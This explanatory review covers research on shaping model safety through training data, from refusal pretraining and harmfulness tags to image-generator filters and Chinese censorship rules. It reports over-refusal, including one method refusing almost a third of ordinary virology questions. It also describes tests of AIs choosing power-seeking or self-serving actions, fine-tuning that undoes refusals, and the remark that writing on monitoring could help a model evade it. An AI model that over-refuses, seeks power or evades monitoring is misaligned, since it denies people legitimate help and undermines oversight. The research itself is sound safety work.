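The team trained models of 1.7 billion parameters and gave them all the same kind of post-training, including examples of refusals, after which every version refused nearly all harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on school maths problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training. The ordinary model's compliance with harmful requests nearly quadrupled.

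The table shows how often each version complied after the maths training, a measure the paper calls the attack success rate. From the third row onwards, each row adds something to the one above. The last column gives the average score on nine tests of general ability.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests fulfilled | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| All the text, unaltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
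| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% | Not given |
| Moral education added | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Harmfulness tags added | about 8% | Not given |

Training on safe text alone made the model five points more likely to comply. That fits Maini and colleagues' view that a model needs some harmful text in its training data to learn to resist harm, but they give no margin of error for the difference. O'Brien and colleagues' similar result came from assistants built by the same project, so it isn't an independent replication.

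The tags lowered compliance the most, from 20.0% to about 8% (the paper gives the final figure as 8.4% in one place and 8.3% in another). Rewritten pages lowered it by 10.2 points compared with safe text alone, refusal dialogues by 8.5, and moral education by 5.1, although the paper says that moral education brought the largest gain. The order of the steps may have affected the size of each drop, since each step had less compliance left to remove than the one before.

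Refusal dialogues closely resemble the responses that score well on the test, so their success isn't surprising. A model trained on the same dialogues only in post-training would have been a useful comparison, and the team ran one like it for the tags. With tags only in post-training, compliance was around 30% after the maths training, almost four times the rate with tags in pretraining. This is the paper's best evidence that the timing of a safety measure matters as well as its content.

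The paper is inconsistent about over-refusal. According to its introduction, safety training made the models modestly less helpful. But when the team gave each model 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects, the safety-trained models were at least as willing to help as the ordinary one.

### When to start

Sam and colleagues tested when in pretraining the same treatments should begin. Each model trained only on safe text until its treatment began.

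The best time to introduce the treated text depended on how the models generated their answers. With ordinary sampling, base models and assistants were safest when the treated text first appeared 20% or 60% of the way through training. After fine-tuning on maths, 20% was best. With the tag-based search, introducing it from the start was best in all three tests, perhaps because the search depends on a strong link between the tag and harmful text. But the search resisted automatically generated jailbreaks better when treatment began at 20% or 60%. Models that started earlier also trained on more treated text, so the experiment doesn't fully separate timing from quantity, although safety didn't rise steadily with quantity.

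The tag-based search may also explain the confusion about over-refusal. Models with early treatment complied with everyday requests slightly more often than the others under ordinary sampling, but refused them slightly more often when the search was used.

Linear probes separated safe text from unsafe text more easily in models that were trained on the treated material earlier. The advantage was clear when the material included tags but slight otherwise. So compared with rewriting harmful text, removing it seems to have only slightly reduced these models' ability to recognise it.

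Rewriting is supposed to keep facts that removal would lose, but the two papers give conflicting evidence. In the timing study, the model given treated text from the start answered 12.7% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 6.0% for the model trained only on safe text. In *Safety Pretraining*, the model given rewritten pages scored 33.0% on questions from the same collection, compared with 34.6% for the safe-only model.

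### Removing discussion of AI

In the other large comparison, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AIs that lie, seize power or kill people makes a model behave worse. Much of the training text about AI describes such machines, and a model told to answer as an AI assistant may draw on it. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, varying only the material about AI.

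For the filtered model, a blocklist removed 9.30% of pretraining documents and 7.88% of midtraining documents. It flagged any document that contained a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "large language models", or that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". The list was meant to catch every relevant document, and it also caught a great deal of ordinary technical writing. The experiment therefore removed most discussion of AI, good and bad, rather than just stories of misconduct.

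Other models were trained on all the original text and on new documents about AI, which made up about 1% of their training data. Language models wrote these documents as news reports, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction. One set shows an AI behaving well in a high-stakes situation, and the other shows it behaving badly.

To test the models, the team had Claude write 4,174 questions from articles, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' stated goals or to the AI's own goals. The new documents described situations like those in the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts. None were written for the 1,503 textbook questions, so those test whether the effect carries over to other situations.

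The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the bad action. "Late" documents appeared only in midtraining, and "last" documents in an extra billion tokens at the very end. After post-training, the team told the models that they were AI assistants, and in the "harmless" column that they were helpful, honest and harmless AI assistants.

| Training text | Articles, base | Articles, post-trained | Articles, "harmless" | Textbook, base | Textbook, post-trained |
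|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 44.7 | 41.0 | 33.5 | 39.6 | 38.8 |
| AI discussion removed | 30.9 | 31.4 | 27.7 | 21.7 | 25.7 |
| Misconduct added throughout | 50.8 | 26.8 | 20.9 | 40.1 | 19.1 |
| Misconduct added late | 67.2 | 46.8 | 42.3 | 59.8 | 41.3 |
| Misconduct added last | 73.5 | 47.5 | 42.6 | 67.9 | 42.6 |
| Good conduct added throughout | 9.2 | 12.4 | 9.3 | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| Good conduct added late | 6.0 | 20.2 | 13.8 | 4.3 | 19.9 |
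| Good conduct added last | 0.9 | 14.4 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 13.5 |
| Removed, good conduct throughout | 4.2 | 10.6 | 7.3 | 4.0 | 8.8 |
| Removed, good conduct late | 2.3 | 17.5 | 12.6 | 0.8 | 14.1 |
| Removed, good conduct last | 2.8 | 14.5 | 12.4 | 1.5 | 12.3 |

Removal cut bad choices by about 14 percentage points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook ones. However, guessing would give 50%, so the unfiltered model's 44.7% is close to no preference. That model also had the strongest bias towards one answer position. The team asked every question with the options in both orders, so this bias pulls the score towards 50%. Part of the gap may therefore come from how well each model handled the question format.

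Adding good examples worked far better than removal, even on the textbook questions. In models trained on these examples, removing other discussion of AI as well made little difference, and almost none after post-training. Writing extra documents is also much easier for developers than finding every mention of AI in a web crawl.

When the misconduct documents were present throughout training, the finished assistant made fewer bad choices than the one trained with no added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure made bad behaviour easier for post-training to target, as adding 4chan text seems to have done for toxicity. But adding misconduct documents late in training or at the very end left the assistant worse, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference.

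General ability fell only slightly on average. Across seven tests, the assistants scored 49% with everything included, 48% with AI discussion removed, and 45–47% with examples of good conduct added. Scores on some tests fell much more. With good examples throughout, the score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical tasks where guessing scores 50%, fell from 66% to 55%. When the good examples came late or last, MMLU scores fell from 53% to 47%. Chance probably accounts for some of these differences, because the team could afford only one training run for each mixture, and one model that combined removal with good examples scored 69% on PIQA.

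### Why good examples did more than removal

Tice and colleagues note that in many of their good-conduct documents, the AI considers the harmful action before rejecting it. A model trained on them learns what misconduct looks like, why it might be tempting, and that an AI rejects it. The filtered model learned none of this, and the team describes it as "likely ignorant" of the issues. It can rely only on a general sense of right and wrong and what it knows about how people behave.

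This explanation is plausible but untested. A direct test would compare documents in which the AI considers misconduct with ones in which it just behaves well. A more mundane explanation is that the documents resembled the test questions. The team wrote the documents to match the article questions, and the textbook questions have the same format and author and similar themes. When the team tried 881 million tokens of fiction instead, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion, it helped much less. They suggest that too much of the fiction is plot and scenery, but accept that resemblance to the test may be the main reason the documents worked better.

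A more serious objection to removal is that a model which has never read about AI misconduct may fail to recognise it, whether in its own plans or in another system's. The test doesn't show whether the filtered model lost this ability, because the model only had to choose the better of two actions that were already spelled out, not notice a problem unaided. The ability matters most in a model whose job is to monitor other AI systems.

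This may also be why the two projects' results on removal differ. To do well on the tests in *Safety Pretraining*, a model has to recognise and refuse harmful requests, which takes some familiarity with harm. In Tice and colleagues' test, it only has to predict what an AI would choose, and removal took out many examples of AIs behaving badly.

Tice and colleagues still see a use for removal. Detailed writing about how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model evade that monitoring, and training it on many good examples wouldn't remove this knowledge. Chen and colleagues' proposal to remove papers on AI deception has a similar aim.

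### Marking hazardous knowledge

The argument for keeping text about hazardous science is that a model must know a subject well to refuse the right questions about it. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), of the Korean company NAVER, apply this idea in *Mark, Don't Erase* with a method called Token Inoculation. They started from fully trained assistants with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

The researchers first gave each assistant further training on biology papers, with a special token in front of every sentence whose hazard score exceeded a threshold. Then they fine-tuned it on 2,000 hazardous questions. It learned to give the hazardous answer when the token was present and, for 500 of the same questions, to refuse when the token was absent. The company never supplies the token to the public, so users should see only the refusals.

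The largest Qwen assistant's score fell from 79.2% to 17.9% on the biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used. That is below the 25% expected from guessing because refusals count as wrong. Its average on general biology, virology and non-science subjects fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Refusal training without the hazardous answers lowered the biology score to 1.9% but also cut that average to 47.9%.

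The team then asked for written answers instead of multiple-choice ones. The table compares their method with refusal training and with RMU, the scrambling method that Rathi and Radford also tested. "Usable detail" means that at least one of three AI judges found practical information in the reply.

| Assistant | Hazardous questions refused | Replies with usable detail | Virology questions refused | Virology answered correctly |
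|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5% | 45.0% | 0.0% | 34.3% |
| Token Inoculation | 87.9% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 29.5% |
| Refusal training | 94.7% | 3.5% | 48.2% | 21.7% |
| RMU | 0.4% | 13.8% | 0.0% | 24.7% |

Lee and colleagues measure how well a model aims its refusals with

$$\text{selectivity} = 1 - \frac{\text{refusal rate on harmless questions}}{\text{refusal rate on hazardous questions}}$$

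On virology, this is 0.66 for Token Inoculation and 0.49 for refusal training. Refusal training leaked less, so Token Inoculation's advantage is that it refused fewer legitimate questions. Token Inoculation still refused almost a third of ordinary virology questions, which a virologist would find hard to accept.

To test whether hazardous knowledge helps assistants refuse more selectively, the team varied the share of correct answers in the marked training examples from 30% to 100%. Across 24 runs, assistants that kept more of this knowledge did refuse more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54. This is better evidence than a simple comparison between methods, because the team controlled how much the assistants knew.

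Lee and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Rathi and Radford's experiment, where hiding medical words improved refusals. But Rathi and Radford checked for over-refusal only with everyday requests, whereas Lee and colleagues used virology, which overlaps heavily with the hazardous questions.

This comparison didn't include a filtered model, so it doesn't show that marking works better than removal. Marking is also unsuitable for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights could insert the token and get hazardous answers, which a model that never learned them couldn't give. If a company keeps its model on its own servers, an attacker can still type the token into a question, but doing so didn't help and slightly increased refusals.

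### How much later training overrides pretraining

If post-training determines an assistant's values anyway, it hardly matters what the base model read. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, followed the values of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers published every stage of its training. A longer account of the work, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, describes the method. At each stage the model answered 43,960 queries that each involve a choice between two of 265 values, such as playfulness and sensitivity about mental health. An AI judge decided which value each answer favoured. From these contests the researchers gave every value *i* a score *s_i*, using the Bradley–Terry model:

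$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}}$$

The ranking changed a lot during Olmo's post-training. Values related to safety rose when the model learned from example answers and fell again during preference training. Reinforcement learning, the last stage, changed little. The fall was unintended, and the model's values may have changed less than it suggests. A summary published by MATS, the mentoring programme that hosted the project, attributes most of the fall to the model being less likely to refuse.

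Studies of other traits also suggest that post-training shapes them. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) examined which questions lead a model to give in to the user. No base model tested scored above 0.15 on a scale where 1 matches the finished model's pattern, while Olmo 3 reached about 0.9 after preference training. In an example from *Value Drifts* (2025), a base model was neutral about immigration and the finished model was supportive.

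These studies watch one model change. They can't show whether a different pretraining dataset would have led to a different assistant. Tice and colleagues' experiment can, because all their models had the same post-training, on more than two million conversations and about 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Comparing the gap between two models before and after gives

$$\text{share surviving} = \frac{\text{gap after post-training}}{\text{gap between base models}}$$

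On the article questions, between 30% and 70% of the benefit of removal remained, depending on how the prompt described the assistant's role. For good examples present throughout, between 61% and 81% of the benefit remained. The benefit also did not fade when the team trained the assistants on another 728 million tokens of exam questions and computer code.

Their post-training was fairly light by commercial standards, and its safety examples covered toxic or dangerous requests rather than deception by an AI. For comparison, the team tested the released version of Olmo 3, which chose the bad action on 13.6% of the article questions, close to the 12.4% for their assistant with added good examples. Thorough ordinary training may achieve a similar result without special documents.

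How much of a model's earlier training survives also depends on the method of later training. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave copies of Llama 3.1 political leanings of different strengths, using survey questions on which most Republicans and most Democrats disagree, and then tried to make the copies neutral. A second round of training on example answers, split about evenly between the parties, made them neutral whatever their starting point. Preference training on an even split barely changed the copies, and strongly partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers. With some training sequences that included reinforcement learning, no mixture of answers made certain copies neutral again. This is only indirect evidence about excluded data, because the leanings came from earlier post-training rather than pretraining, but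 it suggests that relying on preference training to correct a base model could fail.

### Moral reasoning

None of these experiments tested moral reasoning, meaning how a model weighs a dilemma or justifies a judgement. Maini and colleagues and Sam and colleagues measured how often models complied with harmful requests. Lee and colleagues counted exam answers, refusals and leaks. Tice and colleagues' main test asks what an AI should do, but it scores only the letter the model chooses. Sun and colleagues came closer by examining which values a model's answers express, but they had no second model with different pretraining data for comparison. *Safety Pretraining* bases its suggestion that its model "begins to internalize principles" on a lower rate of compliance, which a model could achieve by learning to refuse more.

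No one appears to have published a moral survey of two models that differ only in whether harmful text was removed from their training data. The nearest thing is a personality test of about 8,000 questions that Tice and colleagues gave their models. One question asks whether it is all right to destroy the business of someone who damaged yours. Each question has two answers that show a trait and two that don't. The filtered base model gave more manipulative, narcissistic and callous answers than the unfiltered one. The team thinks the filtered model had learned little about how an AI should behave, so its answers drifted towards random. Removal therefore made the same model score better on one test and worse on another, possibly for the same reason. Post-training erased most of the personality difference.

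Research on morality in language models has mostly compared finished models. Much of it uses moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that base models already represent all five as separate directions in their internal activity, so these representations come from pretraining. Post-training then strengthened care in one Llama model and weakened all five in a Qwen model. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from different companies weigh the five differently, and that most give more weight than American adults do to the concerns liberals stress. Because the companies' training data and other aspects of their models differ in unknown ways, the differences in moral weighting can't be traced to data exclusion.

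*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) searched Olmo 2's training text for passages that matched the model's moral explanations. It found few close matches, and a large share of them came from midtraining and post-training text. But text from those stages is full of worked explanations, so the matches may reflect a shared style rather than the source of the model's moral views.

A proper test would give the same dilemmas to the unfiltered and safe-only models from *Safety Pretraining* before any post-training. The dilemmas would have to leave out anything a model might refuse, or the test would measure refusal again. The models have 1.7 billion parameters and may be too small to reason about a dilemma in any depth, in which case someone would have to train a larger pair.

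## Experiments with image generators

An image generator turns a written description, or prompt, into a picture. It learns from images paired with captions, which developers mostly collect from the web. Many generators are diffusion models. The training software adds random noise to an image, and the model tries to predict that noise from the noisy image and its caption. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the real noise:

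$$\text{loss} = \|\hat{\epsilon}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon\|^2$$

where $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps of added noise, $c$ is the caption, $\epsilon$ is the real noise and $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the prediction. To draw a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the prompt. A separate model, the text encoder, converts the prompt into numbers. Developers often use a ready-made encoder, so filtering the images doesn't change what it has learned about words.

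Developers filter out sexual and violent images because a generator trained on them can produce more, sometimes in response to an innocent prompt. *GLIDE* (2021), which describes an early OpenAI model, reports removing all the pictures of people that the filter could find, along with some violent images and hate symbols. A general-purpose product has to draw people, so later filters were narrower. Fortune (2022) reported that the founder of Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, told users it had to stop its model from generating either children or pornography, presumably because a model that can draw both separately may be able to combine them. The company chose to stop it from generating pornography.

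### How a filter removed women from DALL·E 2's data

OpenAI trained DALL·E 2, released in 2022, on hundreds of millions of captioned images. It reports filtering the training data with two classifiers, one for graphic violence and one for sexual content. It set both to catch nearly everything, even though this caused many false alarms, because it is easier to add knowledge to a model later than to remove it. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images broke none of OpenAI's rules.

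To check the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained one version of GLIDE on filtered data and another on unfiltered data. The filtered version produced less explicit material, as intended. But when asked for "a ceo", the unfiltered version drew more men than women, and the filtered version drew almost only men. OpenAI suspected that pictures of women on the web are more often sexualised, and that its classifiers might also be biased. The captions supported this, as filtering had cut the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%. Most of the text filters in Stranisci and Hardmeier's audit produced a smaller gap.

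Mentions of women therefore fell by about 9% relative to mentions of men (0.86 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 0.91). That seems too small to explain why female chief executives almost disappeared. The loss may have been greater among pictures of people at work, or the model may have amplified it. OpenAI doesn't say how many pictures it generated or counted.

### Reweighting the images that remain

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by multiplying the loss on some of the remaining images, without restoring any that had been removed. An image with a weight of 2 counted as if it appeared twice. In OpenAI's example, a filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats from a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. Dogs then make up a third of the data, and doubling their weight restores the balance.

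Nobody has labelled real images with everything a filter might skew, so OpenAI trained another classifier to find the weights. It drew equal numbers of images from the original and filtered datasets, and the classifier learned to guess which dataset an image came from. Each remaining image *x* then got the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

In the example, dogs make up half of the original data and a third of the filtered data. The classifier should therefore give a dog image a 60% probability of coming from the original dataset, so its weight is 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. The same calculation gives a cat image a weight of 0.75, so each dog counts twice as much as each cat.

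The classifier must not learn exactly which images the filter rejects, because it would then give all the remaining images the same weight, which would correct nothing. OpenAI used a linear probe on a small version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. The probe could pick up broad categories but not the filter's precise rule.

After reweighting, "woman" was 1% less frequent than in the unfiltered data and "man" was 1% more frequent. (OpenAI's post swaps the two words here, but its earlier figures make the meaning clear.) Further training with the weights made the filtered model's pictures much more like the unfiltered model's. OpenAI warns that word counts are only a rough measure of bias. Reweighting aims only to restore the original balance, which already favoured male executives. It does this by giving more weight to the remaining pictures of women, which doesn't bring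 back the variety that the filter removed.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added specific ones for the worst material, partly to reduce the filters' bias against pictures of women (*DALL·E 3 System Card*, 2023). By default, the model drew a disproportionate number of people who looked white, young and female. OpenAI says DALL·E 2 had similar biases, so a filter that removes more pictures of women doesn't necessarily make men the default for every prompt.

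Stability AI had a similar experience with Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose adult-content filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset" (*Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22*, 2022) and made the model worse at drawing people. The company loosened the filter within weeks. Removing a whole category of people also affects how a model draws other subjects. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), Creţu, Kireev and colleagues found that after they filtered pictures of children out of the training data, a model had more trouble producing playgrounds for the prompt "playground" and young women for "woman" or "mother".

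Besides having these side effects, the filters didn't fully work. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) found that Stable Diffusion 2.0 could still generate nudity, and that editing the trained model to suppress nudity reduced it more than filtering the training data did. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) reports that version 2.1 could also generate nudity.

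### Whose pictures a quality filter drops

As with text, a filter with no moral purpose can change who appears in the data. DataComp, a public benchmark for building image datasets, has a raw pool of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs. A standard filter uses CLIP to score how well each caption matches its image and keeps the best 30%. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, applied this filter to 12.8 million of the pairs.

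Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed the filter less often than captions with other identity terms. English captions passed 48% of the time, more than those in any other common language, and websites from non-Western countries tended to have low pass rates. In about 11,000 images where commercial software had found a single face, the software classified 42.1% more faces as male than as female before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, though among faces that looked under 20, female ones were more likely to pass.

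Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", because groups with fewer images lost a larger share of them. Their results for race don't fit that pattern. Faces labelled white were by far the most common, yet they passed the filter less often than faces labelled Latino or Black. Faces labelled Asian passed least often. Software estimated all these labels. The team also accepts that some groups' pictures may come from websites with better captions, in which case the filter would pass groups' images at different rates even if CLIP had no bias.

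DataComp's makers had already run a separate filter for sexual content. In a sample of about 400,000 pairs, the team still found 211 explicit captions, which suggests at least six million in the whole pool. The CLIP filter then removed 200 of the 211, although nobody designed it to filter out explicit content.

### Training with no unsafe images

*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of unsafe material while keeping everything else the same, which none of the studies above did. The team trained a 1.2-billion-parameter generator on about eight million captioned images, most of them made by other AI models. An automated judge, LlavaGuard, labelled 1.2% of the images as unsafe in categories such as violence, nudity, weapons and self-harm. The team removed these images or added extra copies of them, and also trained on smaller datasets. Each model then generated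 images for 9,000 prompts chosen to elicit unsafe images and 1,000 safe prompts. The last column of the table gives the results after further training on entirely safe images.

| Training images | Unsafe training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe output | Unsafe output after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 7.9 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 8.2 million | 412,000 | 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
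| 8.6 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% | 29.3% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% | 30.2% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% | 33.1% |

Models trained on more unsafe images produced more unsafe output, but only for prompts meant to elicit it. With safe prompts, around 1% of each model's output was unsafe. A 3.6-billion-parameter version gave almost the same results, with 16.3% unsafe output when none of its training images were unsafe and 19.7% when 1.2% were.

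The share of unsafe images in the training data affected output more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, 20.6% of output was unsafe when the dataset held eight million images and 26.2% when it held one million. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the one with the smaller dataset trained on each unsafe image about eight times as often. To separate the effect of share from that of repetition, the team doubled the training time on a dataset with 0.6% unsafe images. Unsafe output barely changed, rising from 18.4% to 18.8%.

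### Why unsafe output remains

The model trained without unsafe images still produced unsafe output 16.6% of the time. Mislabelled training images can't explain all of this, because 13.6% of the output was still unsafe when Friedrich and colleagues kept only images that four different judges all considered safe. With real web photographs instead of synthetic images, the figure was 23.1%. Using a text encoder that its developers had trained to suppress unsafe concepts lowered it to 9.6%.

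Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the generator composes unsafe pictures from safe parts, so a model that has seen knives, frightened people and dark rooms can draw an attack without having seen a picture of one. They inferred this by ruling out other causes and didn't test it directly, but a study of much simpler pictures supports it. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained small generators on four shapes in eight colours, leaving out some of the 32 combinations. Models trained on three-quarters of the combinations drew all the missing ones correctly. Training on more combinations helped, but adding more pictures of the same ones didn't.

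The models were much worse at going beyond what they had seen. One that learned to draw circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels failed at 27 pixels and above. If larger generators behave similarly, removing training data should work best for things that a model can't assemble from familiar parts. Friedrich and colleagues' results by category roughly fit this. As the unsafe share of the training data rose from zero to 9.6%, nudity rose from 2.7% to 5.1% of all output, while hate and self-harm showed no consistent trend. The researchers also tested 17 released generators and found that nudity had stayed level since 2022 while self-harm had risen, which would make sense if companies mainly filter nudity.

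Some of the remaining 16.6% may be safe. A quarter of the way through training, the judge flagged about a third of the pictures from the model with no unsafe training images, roughly twice as many as at the end. A partly trained model is unlikely to be better at composing scenes than the finished one, so the judge was probably flagging distorted bodies and smears, and a few of these flaws may remain in the finished model's pictures. In another test, the team found that visual artefacts could trigger the judge.

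Chance also affects the exact figures. The team repeated the main comparison with five training runs and five sets of generated pictures per run. Unsafe output averaged 17.7% without unsafe training images and 21.8% when they made up 1.2% of the training data, so filtering still reduced it. But individual runs without unsafe images averaged anywhere from 14.5% to 19.3%, so the drop from 16.6% to 13.6% with the stricter filter could be partly due to chance.

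### Quality, and what fine-tuning undoes

Filtering had almost no measurable effect on picture quality. On FID, which measures how much a set of generated pictures differs from real ones (lower is better), the model trained with no unsafe images scored 28.1 and the one trained with 1.2% unsafe images scored 27.9. Scores for matching the prompt and for human preference were also close. These tests used everyday captions and didn't measure who appeared in the pictures, so they could easily miss a side effect like the one OpenAI found.

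Fine-tuning on about 3,100 attractive, safe images made every model less safe. Among the models trained on around eight million images, the one trained without unsafe images worsened the most, by 8.7 points, but remained the safest. Friedrich and colleagues think fine-tuning made the models more capable and their pictures more realistic, which also made their unsafe pictures more convincing to the judge.

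Fine-tuning can also undo exclusions made for consent. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a generator on nine million photographs, filtering out paintings and drawings, then taught it the styles of 17 artists using 9 to 50 paintings by each. People preferred its imitations 76.2% of the time over those of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which had trained on a great deal of art but was given only the artist's name. When Stable Diffusion used a stronger method of copying a style, people preferred the new model's imitations only 31.5% of the time, so training on art still helped. But artists who keep their work out of the original data get little protection if anyone can add a few dozen of their paintings later.

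Leaving out unlicensed pictures doesn't necessarily make a generator worse overall. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes CommonCanvas, a family of models trained on roughly 70 million Creative Commons images with AI-written captions. Human raters judged the largest model about as good as Stable Diffusion 2, although its dataset was less than 3% the size of LAION, a standard collection of web images.

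### Which findings apply to language models

Language models also combine familiar parts, and can produce an insult this way but not a laboratory procedure. This may be one reason why, as O'Brien and colleagues proposed, removing data works better on precise knowledge than on propensities.

Li and colleagues' experiment with 4chan posts couldn't separate the effect of the share of toxic text from the effect of the amount. Friedrich and colleagues' results suggest that the share matters more for what a model produces, but those results may not hold for text, or for how well a model recognises abuse.

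The fine-tuning result resembles the effect of maths training in *Safety Pretraining*, but the causes are probably different. The assistants in that paper partly lost their tendency to refuse, whereas Friedrich and colleagues' generators had never been trained to refuse.

The comparison with language models is weaker for moral judgement and recognition of harm. These studies counted what the generators drew and did not test whether a model could tell that a picture was cruel or explain why. Companies often use a separate model to recognise harmful images. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI built a classifier to block sexual images using 100,000 examples of them, so the generator itself did not need to know what such images look like. A language assistant usually has to recognise a harmful request itself before it can refuse, so the same gap in its training data could be more damaging.

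## Deployed models under state censorship rules

China is the clearest case of a government requiring AI companies to exclude political content from training data as well as from answers. Outsiders can't retrain a commercial Chinese model with the missing text restored, so they infer the effects of the exclusion from how finished models behave.

### What the Chinese rules demand

China's main regulation, the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI, requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*). Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch. By November 2025, 611 had done so, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover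 effects of political alignment*, from the think tank CEIAS.

A national standard in force since 1 November 2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, sets out how developers must screen training data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation in 2026. Developers must check a random sample from each source before collecting its data. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", they may not use the source. A source can be a whole web domain, so if 6% of a news site's content were banned, developers would have to exclude the other 94%. They must repeat the check on the data they collect, then filter all of it with methods such as keyword lists, classifiers and manual checks.

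Some of the banned content is political. China has a companion standard on training data. In *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of the draft, CSET notes that the definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and content that shows China in a bad light. China finalised the standard in April 2025, but CSET had not found a public copy of the final text.

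Under the main standard, developers also may not collect pages that a site's robots.txt file puts off limits, and they must balance foreign data, which the standard defines to include data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, with domestic data. At least 90% of a model's sampled output must be free of the 31 risks the standard lists. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit banned content, and answer all others. CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts, because competition between Chinese AI companies is fierce.

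The rules affect training data, post-training and the finished service. Pan and Xu describe a 2025 enforcement campaign in which the regulator reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved the software that blocks sensitive content.

### Words learned from a censored encyclopedia

The cleanest comparison uses word embeddings, which are much simpler than chatbots. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Word embeddings have no post-training or output filter, so the main thing that can differ between them is the text they learned from.

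*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared embeddings that other researchers had trained with the same algorithm on Chinese Wikipedia and Baidu Baike. China has blocked Chinese Wikipedia since 2015. Baidu Baike is 16 times larger and reviews every edit before publication. Its editors must register their real names, and on sensitive pages they may cite only government media. It has no page on the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, and when Yang and Roberts tried to create one, the site returned an error.

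For each political word *t*, they measured how much closer it was to a set of positive words *P* than to a set of negative words *Q*:

$$s(t) = \operatorname{mean}_{p \in P} \cos(t, p) - \operatorname{mean}_{q \in Q} \cos(t, q)$$

They then divided the average difference in *s* between the two encyclopedias by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. They used two sets of positive and negative words. One came from Party propaganda and set words for stability and prosperity against words for chaos and decline. The other was a general dictionary of praise and blame. In the table, a negative number means Baidu Baike's embedding is less favourable than Wikipedia's.

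| Concept | Propaganda words | General praise and blame |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Elections | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Dissidents | −0.91 | 0.50 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Surveillance | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| Historical events | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Figures the Party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |

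Most of the larger differences match the Party's line, and an embedding trained on the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, differed from Wikipedia's in broadly similar ways. Dissidents are an exception, as Baidu Baike's embedding placed them closer to general praise than Wikipedia's did. Yang and Roberts think Baidu Baike has too little text about them to create strong associations. Wikipedia had more links to 12 of the 18 dissidents, despite being much smaller. Its articles presumably also mention arrests and prison, which would move the names closer to negative words. Removing text about a person may therefore leave a model with weak associations for that person rather than negative ones.

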